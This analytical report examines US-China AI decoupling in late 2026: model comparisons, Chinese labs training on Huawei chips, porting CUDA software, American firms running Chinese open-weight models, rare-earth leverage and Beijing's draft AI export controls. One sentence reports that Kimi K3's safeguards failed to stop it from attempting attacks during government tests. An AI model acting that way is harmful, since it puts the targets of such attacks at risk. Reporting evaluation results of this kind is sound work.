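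K3 fits the description less well. It has nearly twice as many weights as scaling01 attributes to Claude Opus 4.8. An analyst quoted by MarketWatch considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna better and cheaper than K3, though the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models performed best on GDPx at almost every price level, and that DeepSeek's v4.1 Flash was competitive only at the lowest prices. Chinese labs make some very economical models, but their largest ones are becoming more like competing American models.

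Most leading Chinese models are released openly, which is a clearer difference. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But openness is a business choice that a company can reverse with its next release. Alibaba already sold Qwen3-Max only as an online service. If other Chinese labs did the same with their best models, the two countries' models would look more alike, but foreign users would lose access to Chinese weights.

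The models also differ in political content. In a test reported by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points. A company could retrain an open-weight model to reduce these matches, so political content is a smaller technical barrier than incompatible chip software.

In most other respects, American and Chinese models differ in degree. Labs in both countries build models that reason before answering, and both concentrate on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. Their approaches to safety may also be converging. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests in July. But in October, Moonshot released an upgraded model that was better at coding and financial research and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI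 launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

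## Which chips, software and models each side uses

Two models with the same test score can be trained on different chips and serve different customers. Test scores are therefore weaker evidence of how far the US and Chinese ecosystems have separated than what labs train on and what companies and armies choose to run. Chinese labs are moving to Chinese chips while American companies adopt Chinese models, so the ecosystems are separating in hardware but becoming more connected in models.

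### Training on Chinese chips

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) reported that labs widely used Chinese chips for inference, but that no lab was known to have pre-trained a top Chinese model on them. V4 is consistent with this, since DeepSeek trained it at least partly on Nvidia-designed chips. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a training system that extends the one DeepSeek built for V3.

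Several companies have since moved more of their training to Chinese chips.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Finished training in June 2026 |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Chinese, maker not named | Finished pre-training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | Released in December 2026 |
| Next Qwen model | Alibaba | Alibaba's own T-Head chips | Reportedly in training |
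| V5 | DeepSeek | Huawei Ascend | Reportedly planned |

The first three rows come from Chi and Xu. The Qwen entry is less certain because it is based on a November headline listed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which often lead AI in China, are only now switching to Chinese chips. The companies that have already finished a model on those chips are not usually the leaders.

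China Telecom's model tied for third place on agent tasks in the Chinese SuperCLUE rankings, 0.4 points behind the leaders' 96.6, according to 云鹏 (2026), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*. When several models score above 96, a test can hide large differences between them. 云鹏 also notes that many Chinese teams have adapted models to run on domestic chips, but very few have trained a large flagship model on them from start to finish.

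The training run was also small by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, and this model uses 17 billion of its 285 billion weights at a time. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek's V3, training would take 6 × 17 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At an assumed 200 trillion operations per second for each chip, the cluster would need about 11 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster about three years, so a lab would need far more chips.

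Delays also slow training more in larger clusters, because more chips have to wait for the slowest. China Telecom's engineers set aside processor cores for training so that logging and other background tasks could not interrupt it. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that this raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 accelerators but by 5–10% on 8,192.

Breakdowns also become more frequent. If a 16-chip machine fails once every 100 days, a company that runs a chatbot on one machine would have a short interruption every few months. A cluster of 512 such machines would have about five failures a day, and any of them could stop the whole training run until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

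Post-training needs fewer chips than pre-training, so labs can move it to Huawei chips sooner. The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek's largest V4 model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training a smaller V4 model further on Ascend chips, using texts about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. A lab could therefore pre-train on Nvidia chips, perhaps rented abroad, and do most of the remaining work on Huawei's.

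Companies that move to Chinese chips still face a chip shortage. Chi and Xu report that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and mainly blamed limited computing power. MiniMax redesigned M4 so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations.

### Why software for Nvidia chips is hard to move

Most developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which hides the details of the chip. The framework runs *kernels*, small programs that each carry out an operation on a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's CUDA platform supplies kernels for Nvidia chips, tools for writing new kernels, and libraries that move data between chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. BCG says developers would have to rewrite most AI code now in commercial use before it could run on CANN.

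A simple model may need few changes to move from Nvidia to Ascend chips, because both platforms have kernels for common operations. Leading models use less common operations, and engineers often write kernels by hand to make these fast. An Ascend chip does matrix arithmetic in one unit and most other arithmetic in another, so engineers may need to redesign a fast Nvidia kernel for Ascend.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes what this involved for two models from the DeepSeek V4 family on a machine with 16 Ascend chips. One model graded other models' answers and the other answered questions about images. Yu had to:

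- correct Huawei's plug-in for the vLLM inference program with twelve separate patches;
- switch off several features that would have made the models faster;
- restart the service automatically when low-level chip faults stopped it.

Some bugs crashed the program immediately. A more dangerous one appeared when Yu split a model into two stages on different chips. Streams of information that should have stayed distinct became identical partway through, but the model kept producing output from the corrupted data. After the repairs, the image model matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests.

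Yu traces many of the problems to combinations of features that the plug-in had not been tested with. CUDA has had many more users to find and fix such bugs. The study covers one machine and one version of software that changes quickly, so Huawei may have fixed some of these faults already.

Moving a model is largely a fixed cost, so big companies can bear it more easily. Suppose a move takes 20 engineers one year, at $150,000 each. The total of $3 million is 1.5% of the price of a cluster with 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, but more than nine times the price of 16 such chips, so a small company will usually wait for someone else to do the work.

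Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers had for years tuned most inference software for CUDA and left Chinese chipmakers to adapt it. DeepSeek has now done some of that adaptation. The V4 paper describes a method for speeding up models, which DeepSeek had tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the company released the code only for CUDA. On 1 December 2026 it released DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips, as open source.

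The operating data Chi and Xu report for DeepInfer suggest that inference on Ascend can make commercial sense. One card brought in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, revenue from a $20,000 card would match its purchase price after about seven weeks of continuous work. Electricity, networking, staff and idle hours would lengthen the payback period.

Chinese labs that leave CUDA still lack a common platform, because China has many chipmakers with their own software. If six labs each adapted their models to 21 chipmakers' products, they would need 126 adaptations. With a common software layer, each lab and chipmaker would connect once, for a total of 27 connections. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is building such a layer, FlagOS, which already connects 21 chipmakers. Chi and Xu report that it can adapt a new model to 12 chips within a day.

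The two countries still share a lot of software above the kernel level. The *SLAI T-Rex* team used an Ascend version of TorchTitan, a training tool from the American-led PyTorch project. If Chinese chips work well with such tools, engineers can stop using CUDA and keep the rest of the software they know.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in April and added DoorDash in July. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

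Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

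DoorDash's answers give the best measure of dependence. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One of them was part of a larger system, and DoorDash estimated that replacing it could take six months. It said it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. In Keohane and Nye's terms, DoorDash is sensitive to a loss of Chinese models but not very vulnerable to it.

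Spending figures would omit nearly all of this. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, because anyone can download the weights for free. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China, as the committees acknowledged.

Downloads suggest that many other companies are doing the same. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the committees' findings. BCG says Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in late 2025. But downloads are a poor guide to how much Chinese models are used, because a company can download a model once and use it for millions of requests, while an automated test may download the same small model hundreds of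 times.

Price explains much of their appeal. In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25, according to BCG. A company that used a billion tokens a day would save about $3.5 million a year with Kimi. American labs also sell models cheaper than GPT-5.5, but few of their open-weight models are among the best. In an independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

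American companies often use both closed and open models. Rhodium Group describes them using closed frontier models for the most complex work and cheap open ones for routine tasks. This limits how much a company would lose if it had to give up either kind.

#### What the chairmen propose

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models and set a standard for tracing a model's origin. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers.

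A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could also reduce their use elsewhere, because a large supplier may not want to maintain separate models for the government and its other customers. The ban would be hard to enforce without the bill of materials, because a contractor using Composer 2 might not know that it was using a Moonshot model.

Chinese industry experts called the inquiry into DoorDash politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The warning about costs is plausible because Chinese models are cheaper. The chairmen's main reply is that removing Chinese models later would cost more. DoorDash's estimates support this for models built deeply into a product, but not for most of the company's other uses.

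#### Adoption in other countries

Companies in third countries can combine the two stacks more freely. BCG says they face fewer legal barriers and can still manage the technical difficulties. Chinese suppliers benefit from existing trade because China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South.

American policy has also made open weights more attractive abroad. Rhodium Group reports that the sudden suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthened fears that a foreign government could cut off access to closed models. Singapore and the UAE, which have built models on Qwen, do not face that risk with the copies they already hold.

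#### Whether Chinese labs will keep sharing their best models

Chinese labs differ in whether they publish the weights of their models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was its strongest model last summer, while Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms let a lab charge its biggest customers while leaving the weights free for everyone else.

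The committee believes China plans to make other countries dependent on it. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also says leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear the losses. A lab that loses money has a commercial reason to close its best models, but Beijing has a reason to keep them open because it wants international influence.

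If Chinese labs stopped publishing, American users would feel the effects slowly, as their downloaded copies fell behind newer models.

### American models and foreign products in China

Chinese customers have much less access to American models than Americans have to Chinese ones. BCG says American frontier models are generally unavailable to customers in China, and foreign cloud providers have a negligible share of its cloud market. Some Chinese engineers have used American models anyway. In November, TechNode carried a report that ByteDance was tightening access to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, even for employees who paid for it themselves.

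Foreign companies use a different model in China. Apple works with OpenAI in most markets and with Alibaba in China, where developers received its Qwen-based version for testing in November. Mercedes-Benz is putting ByteDance's Doubao in its updated E-Class. Each product keeps its brand in China but uses AI from a separate ecosystem there.

China's domestic demand is large enough to support a separate market. BCG cites a projection that China, which has about 17% of the world's population, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. Public attitudes may help, as more than 85% of people in China agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45% in the United States.

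Chinese AI companies still compete abroad despite having a separate home market. ByteDance, for example, reportedly earns half of the revenue from its video-generation model, Seedance, outside China.

### What military purchasing records show

The House committees also examined Chinese military procurement records. A July 2026 tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek, according to IANS. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network not connected to the internet.

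These records are good evidence that military buyers want Chinese commercial models and that open weights suit them, since a closed model would not work on an isolated network. Such a network also needs its own chips because it cannot use computing power rented over the internet. IANS's account does not name the chips, so these examples do not show whether the Chinese military runs its models on Huawei's processors or on diverted Nvidia ones.

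A buyer may cancel a tender or accept something other than what it requested. Even a completed purchase doesn't show how often soldiers use a model or how well it works. Armed forces also keep their most sensitive purchases secret, so public records probably overrepresent training, logistics and office work. Two examples are too few to show how common such purchases are.

The committees point out that large American companies use some of the same model families. They can do so because the weights are published. The Chinese military can download those weights itself, so it gets nothing more when Airbnb runs a Qwen model on its servers.

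The chairmen's proposed ban would cover the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work on those systems. If Congress adopted it, each country's armed forces would rely on models from its own ecosystem or its allies', whichever models civilian companies used.

### Research and training data

China now produces about a third of the most-cited 10% of AI publications worldwide, more than the United States, according to BCG. This share reflects the influence of Chinese research but not how closely the two countries work together, which joint papers and career moves would measure more directly. BCG's talent ranking assigns researchers to their employers, so it does not track how many have moved between the two countries.

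Technical papers give some evidence that ideas still move between the US and China. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Moonshot later adapted for large models. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI, among others, for a technique that lets parts of V4 give almost no weight to any earlier text. In the other direction, the American company Anysphere built a product on Moonshot's work. Chinese companies also use each other's methods. China Telecom, for example, combined DeepSeek's attention designs with an efficiency method from Zhipu.

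Chip controls do not prevent people from reading published papers, so this exchange could continue even if the two sides used entirely different hardware. It would weaken if labs published less or designed more of their methods around one side's chips.

Chinese labs also buy training data from the United States. American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from them, according to a Forbes report that the committees cite but have not confirmed. The chairmen want closer scrutiny of these sales. Experts elsewhere could take over much of the work, though perhaps not quickly in fields where American firms have recruited the best specialists.

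### Links at each layer

In the table, "separating" means that a link remains but the dependent side is replacing it.

| Layer | State in late 2026 | Direction of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Separating slowly | China depends on Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Separating | China depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Chips for training | Separating | China depends on Nvidia, especially for its leading models |
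| Chips for inference | Separating faster | China depends on Nvidia, but can replace it more easily |
| Data centres and cloud | Separate at home, linked through third countries | Chinese labs depend on American chips abroad |
| Chip software | Separating | Chinese developers depend on CUDA |
| Open-source tools | Linked | Chinese labs depend on American-led projects, and also contribute to them |
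| Training data | Linked | Chinese labs depend on American data firms and on distillation |
| Open-weight models | Linked | American companies depend on Chinese labs, but most can switch |
| Closed models | Mostly separate | Some Chinese engineers use American coding tools |
| Applications | Mostly separate | Foreign brands in China depend on Chinese models |
| Military models | Mostly separate | Chinese tenders ask for Chinese models; hardware unknown |
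| Published research | Linked | Each side uses the other's methods |

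## What China's government is doing about its dependence

China's government wants Chinese companies to need fewer foreign products while keeping other countries dependent on Chinese ones. In an April 2020 speech to a Communist Party commission, Xi Jinping said China should be able to supply itself in an emergency and should tighten other countries' dependence on its production, so that they would hesitate to cut it off. Most of the government's later spending, purchasing orders and export rules serve one aim or the other.

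### The Five-Year Plan and AI Plus

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. Party leaders had set its priorities the previous October, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in fields including integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. Foreign suppliers lead in most of these. The leaders also promised to carry out AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

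AI Plus sets a vague target of 70% penetration by 2027 and a further target of 90% by 2030. Both targets concern how widely people use AI, regardless of who made the hardware, so a factory that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips would count as much as one that runs it on Huawei chips.

The two policies can therefore conflict. AI would spread fastest if companies bought whichever chips worked best, but Chinese chipmakers need customers before their chips are as good as foreign ones. Beijing has tried to pursue both policies by steering inference towards Chinese chips and allowing some imports for training.

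### Money spent and results

The main state investor in chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion), is slightly less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter. A separate state fund for AI started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Local governments, state banks and tax relief add a lot more public support.

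Beijing started the Big Fund eight years before the first large package of AI chip controls, so it already wanted substitutes for American chips. The fund's second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third, raised after the controls, was 69% larger than the second. That fits the view that the controls sped up an existing policy, though three rounds of fundraising are weak evidence.

| Aim | Result so far |
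|---|---|
| Meet 70% of China's chip demand from Chinese production by 2025 (set in 2015) | About 23% in 2023, according to the research firm TechInsights, including foreign-owned factories in China |
| Replace foreign AI chips | Nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025 |
| Fill at least half of new chip factories with Chinese machines (a rule Reuters reported in 2025) | Foreign firms still have about three quarters of the market for machines |
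| Make high-bandwidth memory | CXMT is starting production, with 20–30% of its chips usable |

Some of the money produced nothing. A company in Wuhan planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory but collapsed before it made any chips for sale. In 2022, investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers on suspicion of corruption. But the fund also backed SMIC and CXMT, on which China's AI chips now depend. Subsidies have worked best at expanding factories that could buy foreign machines, while progress in replacing those machines with Chinese ones has been much slower.

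### Orders against buying American chips

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, which Washington had just agreed to let the company sell again. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

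Local governments also offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. If a $20,000 chip draws two kilowatts all year and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,400 a year. The subsidy is then worth up to $700 a year, or 3.5% of the chip's price. That offsets some of the cost of the extra power that Chinese systems use, but wouldn't persuade a company to accept a much worse chip.

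Beijing gives many of these orders privately, which makes them hard to document but easy to reverse. It has used that flexibility with Nvidia's H200, approving small numbers while leaving a reported 600,000 in Hong Kong. Refusing the rest hurts Chinese labs, which are very short of compute. Beijing may be protecting Huawei's market, or it may be trying to get an offer of better chips. If it also turned down Nvidia's newest generation, protecting Huawei would be the more likely explanation.

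### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Since April 2025, exporters of seven of these metals have needed a licence for each sale from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Exporters must tell MOFCOM who will use the material and for what, so the licences give Beijing information about users as well as the power to refuse sales.

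As a result, China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford briefly closed a car factory for lack of magnets. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. Beijing used minerals to regain access to this part of the AI stack by agreeing to speed up export licences, and Washington lifted the restrictions in July.

MOFCOM announced much broader controls in October, ten days after BIS published its rule on affiliates, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The controls added five elements and, as Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* explains, covered some goods made outside China. Sellers of certain foreign-made magnets and materials would need Chinese permission if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1%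 of the goods' value. A Japanese company selling a $1,000 magnet to a German customer could have needed a licence because the magnet contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. MOFCOM also planned to review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case.

This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. The government had been building the legal basis for it for some time. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* compares China's 2024 rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American export regulations.

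#### Which truce terms still hold

The truce of November 2025 suspended only some of China's controls.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, some foreign-made goods, related technology and some battery materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
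| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |

China's suspension of its new rare earth controls runs until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) had earlier suspended the ban on gallium and the other two minerals, but it covered only one paragraph of the 2024 order and left the military ban in place. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that Beijing extended this suspension by two months in late November. The American affiliates rule is also due to return on 10 January, so each government can threaten the other with restrictions that take effect that day unless they agree on another extension.

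Beijing has also used export controls against Japan, a leading supplier of chipmaking machines and materials. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities* records a ban on dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations in February 2026. MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more in June, saying they strengthened Japan's military. The stated reason was unrelated to chips, but the bans show Tokyo how Beijing could retaliate if Japan joined further American controls.

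#### How quickly others could replace the supply

Japan's experience suggests that replacing a dominant supplier takes a long time. China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010. Japan then paid for mines elsewhere, recycled more and redesigned products, but it took over a decade to cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%.

Progress has been faster since 2025. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia that year, and the Pentagon invested in MP Materials, an American mining company that plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from about 2028. That output could replace roughly a sixth of the 58,000 or so tonnes China exported in 2024. A mine begun in 2025 will open in 2033 if it takes the average eight years.

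The AI industry would be easier to protect than carmakers, because chipmaking machines need only a small tonnage of magnets. A government could stockpile a few years' supply or give toolmakers priority. Much of Beijing's leverage over chip policy therefore comes from the pressure that carmakers and arms manufacturers put on Washington when they run short of magnets.

### The draft controls on AI technology

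On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in a draft that also covers medicine and solar power. The draft would add the AI technologies to a catalogue with two lists. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence to export those on the restricted list, according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*. They can export most other technology after filing a record of the contract.

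| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on the state's most sensitive data; agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
| Licence needed | Models trained on data the state classes as "important"; other agents above a set performance; AI that helps find software flaws |
| Automatic licence | Releasing technology as open source; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; having chips made in foreign factories |
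| Not covered | Technology that is already public; use of a model through an app, website or programming interface |

These examples come mostly from 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) and a MOFCOM spokesperson's answers to reporters. 上游新闻 republished its article from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television. The draft also covers fast connections between chips in large clusters and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the design of AI chips with stacked parts.

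A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreign customers access to a restricted model that runs on its own servers, but would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors sensitive transfers.

上游新闻 lists three of the draft's numerical tests for advanced technology: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than two trillion weights, and a place in the world's top ten. BIS used the same computing threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed model weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above the second threshold, while DeepSeek's largest V4 model, with 1.6 trillion, is below it. A model that met the ranking test could later fail it if other models overtook it, even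 if the rules stayed the same.

#### What the open-source exemption leaves to Beijing

The exemption for public technology covers weights that are already online, but a new model isn't public until its developer releases it. If the model contains restricted technology, the developer will need a licence before releasing it, although the spokesperson said approval would come almost as soon as the company applied.

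That step could matter a great deal in the 2030s because it would give Beijing a procedure for approving each important release. Beijing could then make approval less automatic whenever it wanted to keep a model inside China. For now it has chosen a light version. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described private talks last summer in which the options ran from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that officials were also considering controls on training data and chip designs. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed it in response to companies' concerns.

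The automatic licence for having chips made abroad also suggests that Beijing does not expect imminent decoupling. A government preparing for that would have little reason to make it easier for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

#### The duty to register

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and Beijing has not yet issued a final list. But one part took effect immediately. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. They must register if:

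- they transfer ownership of the technology, such as a patent, to someone abroad;
- they license it for use abroad;
- its owner, or whoever controls the owner, becomes a foreign entity;
- MOFCOM tells them to.

Companies report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and since released models and licensed them abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Their registrations show that the system can work quickly for favoured companies, but are little evidence of what would happen to a model that officials considered dangerous.

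### Keeping companies and engineers in China

The third trigger for registration applies to a company that tries to leave China. Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers, became known for an AI agent in 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion, and MOFCOM began examining whether the deal broke its technology export rules. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, China's foreign-investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

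The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal confidential information.

Such limits keep existing knowledge in China but may reduce the number of new companies there. Investors will pay less for a start-up they may never be able to sell to a foreign buyer, and founders who want foreign customers have a reason to incorporate elsewhere before they build anything valuable. Chinese labs that already lack compute could also find it harder to raise money.

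### The response to the November 2026 rule

Beijing usually answers new American restrictions quickly. Besides its ten-day response to the affiliates rule, it retaliated in August 2026 after American regulators restricted foreign-made communications equipment and robots and banned imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour. The Chinese measures included tighter controls on drone-related exports, penalties for seven American companies and China's first national-security investigation of imports, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026).

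Beijing has responded more mildly to the American rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that observers saw the extension as an effort to avoid escalation.

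Beijing had several reasons to wait. The rule pushes Chinese companies away from rented American chips and towards domestic ones, as Beijing's own orders are meant to do. Data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences, so the full cost isn't yet clear. Beijing extended the suspension for only two months, so it can reconsider three weeks before that deadline.

The summit settled little about AI chips and export controls, which remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The leaders discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found that they had changed no tariffs. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens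 his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi in 2026.

The US and Chinese governments made more progress on safety. BigGo Finance reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for both countries to keep AI under human control. The two governments can cooperate on safety even while their hardware industries separate, because this cooperation doesn't require them to sell each other chips.

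### Whether the controls hurt

Chinese officials often describe American controls as futile, but executives at Chinese labs say their companies are short of computing power. Xi told the Dutch prime minister in March 2024 that no force could stop China's scientific and technological progress. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and he still blamed scarce compute in 2026. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

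Both those who claim progress in replacing foreign chips and those who complain of a shortage have reasons to exaggerate. Claims of progress can make export controls look futile, so foreign governments are less likely to join them, and Chinese investors are more likely to back domestic suppliers. Executives who complain of a shortage have an excuse for trailing American labs and an argument for more funding and for being allowed to import Nvidia chips.

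Both groups' actions support the executives. Chinese buyers have paid about three times last year's price for servers with H200s, and labs have rented chips abroad despite the legal risk. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal, which suggests the controls were having an effect. Xi has also been more candid at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and work on advanced chips and basic software.

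The officials may still be right about the long run. A shortage in 2026 is compatible with controls that fail by 2036.

### China's best strategy under each outcome

| Outcome | Best strategy for China | Signs that Beijing has chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Buy the best foreign hardware, keep domestic suppliers alive with smaller orders, and trade mineral supplies for lasting access | Beijing lets state-funded data centres buy foreign chips and grants long-term rare-earth licences |
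| Partial divergence | Import chips for training, use Chinese ones for inference, publish models abroad and hold mineral controls in reserve | Beijing keeps approving limited imports and open-source releases, and renews the truce a few months at a time |
| Decoupling | Stockpile foreign parts, reserve the home market for Chinese suppliers and keep the best models and engineers in China | Beijing bans foreign AI chips altogether, blocks the release of a leading model and denies rare earths to foreign toolmakers |

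Convergence would give Chinese labs the most compute soonest, but it depends on a promise that Washington could break. China would still want a domestic chip industry as insurance, which would be easier to fund if its chips were good enough to sell abroad.

Under partial divergence, China benefits from waiting if it can replace foreign chipmaking machines and memory before other countries replace its rare earths. China would have working EUV machines around 2030 under an optimistic forecast, while a typical mine begun in 2025 would open in 2033. These dates are close enough that neither government can count on its leverage outlasting the other's, which gives both a reason to keep extending the truce.

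If China chose to decouple, it would benefit from using its mineral leverage while other countries still needed the supply. But if it acted before its factories could manage without foreign servicing, the United States and its allies could respond by withdrawing engineers and spare parts. Even if China had already decided on a complete break, it would therefore do best to wait until it had solved its memory and machine problems.

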